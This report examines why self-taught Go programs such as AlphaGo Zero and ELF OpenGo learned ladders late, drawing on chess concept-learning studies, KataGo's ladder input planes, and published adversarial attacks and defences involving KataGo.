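Ladders are not rare in strong human play. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder patterns from their human games, although several may come from the same ladder and most of them probably did not decide the game. A convolutional network trained on those games still learned little about how ladders turn out. The human players could read ladders, so the explanation that neither player in self-play can read them cannot be the whole one.

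The claim that partial knowledge is useless also goes too far. A ladder that starts near the edge or near a breaker ends within a few moves, so the network has easy cases to start with. Moving from short ladders to long ones is harder, and depends on the network as well as the games. Convolutional layers that have learned to pass information along a short ladder do not automatically pass it along a longer one, so the network also needs enough examples of long ladders.

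### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test the explanations directly, researchers would start with an ordinary training run, using a 20-block network and 1,600 simulations a move, and save the network at regular intervals. They would then change one part of the training at a time to see which change makes the program learn ladders sooner.

| Cause tested | Change | What stays the same |
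|---|---|---|
| Network design | Replace some residual blocks with Transformer blocks | Search settings and starting positions |
| Search | Recalculate the policy's targets with a search that solves ladders exactly | Network design, recorded games and their results |
| Training signal | Start some self-play games from ladder positions, half working and half broken | Network design and search settings |

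The search test has to use recorded games. If the players had an exact ladder solver during self-play, the outcomes of ladders would no longer be random, and the experiment would change the training signal as well as the search. The comparison network would train on the same games with the original targets.

Another option is to remove tree search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a network with nearly the same body as AlphaGo Zero's by self-play without tree search, and it reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo. Their method mostly learns the value of a move from the network's estimates for the position immediately after it. If this program also learned ladders late, tree search would be less likely to be the main cause, though the two training methods also differ in other ways.

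The experiment would test every saved network on the same boards, with ladders in all four diagonal directions and breakers between 3 and 16 points away. Each board with a broken ladder would be paired with a nearly identical one where the breaker is moved just far enough for the ladder to work. Testing the networks both without search and with 1,600 simulations would show whether the policy had learned the ladder or the program needed search to play it correctly. Each run would need several repeats, because ELF OpenGo's strength varied so much during training.

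Ladder length matters when interpreting the results. Suppose extra ladder games helped the convolutional network with short ladders but not long ones, while the network with Transformer blocks learned both. Then both the training signal and the network design would have contributed to the delay. A run that combined the extra games with the Transformer blocks could measure how much the effect of each change depends on the other.

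## What the finding has been taken to show

Without such an experiment, the cause of the delay is still unknown, but writers have drawn broad conclusions from it. Some take it as evidence that machines acquire skills in a different order from people. Others cite ladders to show that a program can play superbly and still read tactics badly. A third view is that the comparison with human beginners was uneven and the delay is less surprising than it sounds.

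### A different order of learning

In 2017, The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* described AlphaGo Zero's progress as "eerily human-like" at some times and "decidedly alien" at others. It gave the greedy capturing at about three hours as an example of the first and the ladder as an example of the second. According to the article, human novices soon learn to extrapolate the ladder's repeating pattern, but AlphaGo Zero "is not capable of extrapolation" and so took longer than expected to learn it.

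DeepMind's paper supports only part of this. Silver and colleagues called the late learning surprising, which is close to "longer than expected", but they did not explain it or mention extrapolation. The claim is also too strong if taken literally, because most middle-game positions in Go are new, and a network that could not apply what it had learned to them would play badly. A narrower version is more plausible, since the researchers who examined Leela Zero's network found that it judged ladders of unfamiliar lengths much less well.

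In a 2019 post, Facebook AI Research attributed ELF OpenGo's strength to its not learning as people do. According to the post, the program learns from whether it won or lost, without knowing which moves mattered most. It gets no advice from stronger players and never plays an opponent better than itself. This account omits the search's visit counts, which give the network a target for every move. Facebook AI Research also wrote that ELF OpenGo learns the end of the game before the opening, the reverse of how people learn, but the team's own paper gives only weak support for that.

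Two of the post's remarks about ladders overstate the evidence. The first is that ELF OpenGo never fully masters them "like AlphaZero". DeepMind reported late learning, not a lasting failure, and the same paragraph of the post also describes this accurately. The second, in a caption, is that bots cannot generalise from individual examples of ladders. The main text calls this only "likely", and Leela Zero has a channel that detects breakers for many combinations of ladder and breaker, which is evidence against the caption's stronger wording.

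Chess offers a much better record of the order in which a self-taught program learns. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) saved networks throughout a training run of a million steps and tested how well a handful of human chess concepts could predict each network's value for a position. Material, meaning which side has the stronger set of pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000, and control of space came later still. The researchers describe learning material early as consistent with how people start, since piece values are among the first things chess beginners learn.

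Openings developed differently in human play and in AlphaZero's training. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly all players began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the range of first moves widened over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down. The entropy of first moves, which is zero when everyone plays the same move, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits in human games and fell from 4.32 to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in AlphaZero's training. But this compares one program's training with five centuries of chess history, not with how one person learns the game.

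The former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between successive versions of AlphaZero and thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues suggest that tactics came first because their results appear within a few moves, whereas seeing a positional advantage takes a deeper search. A ladder is also a tactic, but its result can be dozens of moves away, so on this account it should be learned late. The supporting measurement is slight. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in games from tactical openings and 343 in games from positional ones.

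The chess work also bears on whether another run would learn concepts in the same order. A second training run produced a very similar sequence, but four runs split evenly over the best reply to a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez. Broad skills may therefore develop in a more stable order than particular preferences. The best evidence that DeepMind's observation about ladders was not an accident of one run is that ELF OpenGo was also slow to learn them.

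### Ladder information as an input

The claim that strong play can coexist with weak tactical reading does not depend on how people learn. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives two examples: ELF OpenGo "often mishandled ladders", and researchers found ways to exploit KataGo, a leading open Go program. The word "often" is accurate only for the difficult positions that Facebook tested.

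Programmers had worked around the problem before AlphaGo Zero. The first AlphaGo, described by DeepMind in 2016, received two input planes about ladders. One marked moves that would capture stones in a ladder, and the other marked moves that would escape from one. An ordinary search routine computed both planes before the network processed the position. DeepMind removed them for AlphaGo Zero, so the new program had to learn what its predecessor had received as input.

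KataGo's developer David Wu, who posts as lightvector, put ladder information back. As Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but its network receives some computed facts about the board. Four of its 18 input planes are about ladders:

- Three planes mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier.
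- One plane marks points where a move would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.

In the example from the start of this report, the planes would mark the black stone at D4 if the board had no breaker and leave it unmarked if there were a black stone at J11, so the network would not need to trace the diagonal. It would still have to judge whether to play the ladder, because a capture may be too small to matter, and the forcing moves of a broken ladder are occasionally worth playing for their effect on the far side of the board.

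Wu measured the combined effect of KataGo's Go-specific help. After about two days of training, the full version was rated 1,329 Elo and a version without this help was rated 1,168, so the full version should win about 72% of games between them. The weaker version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same level. But Wu removed the liberty counts, the markings for permanently safe areas and two shortcuts for ending games along with the ladder planes. The ladder planes' share of the 161-point difference is therefore unknown, and the experiment does not show how many ladder mistakes either version made.

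In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues treat the ladder problem as solved in KataGo because of this input. They add that such a fix works only for known flaws, and their own attack exploits one they did not know about when they began.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's network fixed while the adversary learned, and the adversary could use that network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo nearly every time.

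**The best-known attack exploits misjudged ring-shaped groups, not ladders.** The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo rates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Wu hypothesizes that information travels around the loop inside the network, which counts the same liberties again on each lap. Wang and colleagues list ladders and ring-shaped groups as separate weaknesses of Go programs. KataGo also received computed ladder information in the games it lost, so the attack parallels the ladder problem but does not result from it.

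In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

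The table gives results for attacks on ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues measured the results up to May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues measured all the later ones except the 27%. That figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Its simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
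| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, original adversary | 1,600 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most rows involve a different adversary, so the table doesn't reliably show whether KataGo got better or worse. It shows that each defence failed against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo lost many games even with far more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level. The vision transformer is weaker, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations a move, half the number in the table.

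Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. Another adversary, atari-adversary, is named for its habit of leaving many stones in atari, not for ladders. KataGo's developer confirmed in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that it also attacks ring-shaped groups.

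Changing the network affects the ladder and ring weaknesses differently. Transformer blocks clearly improved ladder predictions in the experiment by Ju and colleagues, whereas the vision transformer still lost most of its games to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the ring problem and suspect self-play training instead. The contrast is incomplete, since they also cite work in which a mixed network handled ring positions better than a convolutional one, though not reliably.

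ELF OpenGo's professional opponents never won by exploiting its misjudgements of ladders, whereas a human expert can learn the ring attack and consistently beat KataGo with it. Ladders show that a very strong program can have a tactical weakness, and the attacks on KataGo showed that an opponent can exploit such a weakness to win regularly.

### An uneven comparison with beginners

Beginners learn ladders early because somebody shows them one. Teachers introduce the pattern early partly because it is easy to explain, so its place in a Go course is weak evidence of how soon people would find it on their own. Nobody showed AlphaGo Zero a ladder, so it would be closer to compare it with people who know only the rules and play only each other. DeepMind offered no evidence about such people.

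The program had advantages of its own. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on whether contests between people and game programs are fair, discusses the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection to the idea that AlphaGo Zero began as a blank slate. Marcus regards it as a hybrid, in which learning builds on knowledge from its designers, who supplied the rules and the tree search. The program could not have learned either for itself. It also played millions of games. Marcus's argument is about how much credit learning deserves for the program's success, but it also applies to the ladder comparison, since people and the program started with different kinds of help.

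People and programs were also held to different standards. A beginner who has "learned ladders" understands the idea and can follow an easy one to the edge. Facebook's test was harder, and many people would still choose wrong moves in it long after their first lesson. The Facebook post describes looking 30 or more moves ahead as commonplace for human players and says that people learn ladders "ultimately better", but it gives no human results on the 100 test ladders. Testing players of different grades on those positions would allow a direct comparison with the programs.

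This objection weakens the comparison with people, but a lack of teaching cannot by itself explain why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. Nobody taught the program about life and death, capturing races or corner openings either, and it learned all of them before ladders.

### What "simple" means here

Part of the surprise comes from calling ladders simple, which can mean several things. A ladder has a short description, because a four-move pattern repeats until something gets in the way. An ordinary search routine can also solve one easily, which is why KataGo can compute ladders for every position. But a ladder can take many moves to play out, 58 in the example that crosses the board, and for a convolutional network that length matters more than the short description.

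In computational theory, ladders are hard. Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp proved in 2000 that deciding whether a ladder works is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

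The theorem does not explain AlphaGo Zero's difficulty with ladders, however. It covers boards of any size and positions built to give the players many choices, like a much larger version of lightvector's puzzle with six turning points. Ordinary ladders on a 19-by-19 board offer few such choices, so they are easy cases of a problem that is hard in general.

### Where the readings disagree

A delay in learning ladders is enough to support the claim about learning order, even if the finished AlphaGo Zero read ladders correctly, as Silver reported. The claim about weak tactics requires evidence that a strong program keeps making mistakes. ELF OpenGo and some later Leela Zero networks did, but DeepMind published no such evidence for the finished AlphaGo Zero.

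The readings also differ in how much they depend on how people learn. If self-taught beginners were also slow to discover ladders, there would be much less support for the idea that the program learned in a distinctively machine-like order. The case for weak tactics would be unaffected, because it rests on comparing a program's ladder play with its own general strength. The chess results do not settle the question of order. AlphaZero learned the value of material early, as people do, but its range of openings narrowed, whereas the range played by humans had widened.

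There is also disagreement about how much it would help to add ladder positions to self-play. If the delay came mainly from a lack of teaching, the extra positions should remove most of it. KataGo's results with ring-shaped groups suggest some caution. Training on a few hand-picked positions stopped the original attack, but the network did not generalise well to rings of other shapes and sizes, and retrained adversaries kept finding rings that it misjudged. Ladders vary less than rings, so examples might work better for them, but the published KataGo experiments do not test this.
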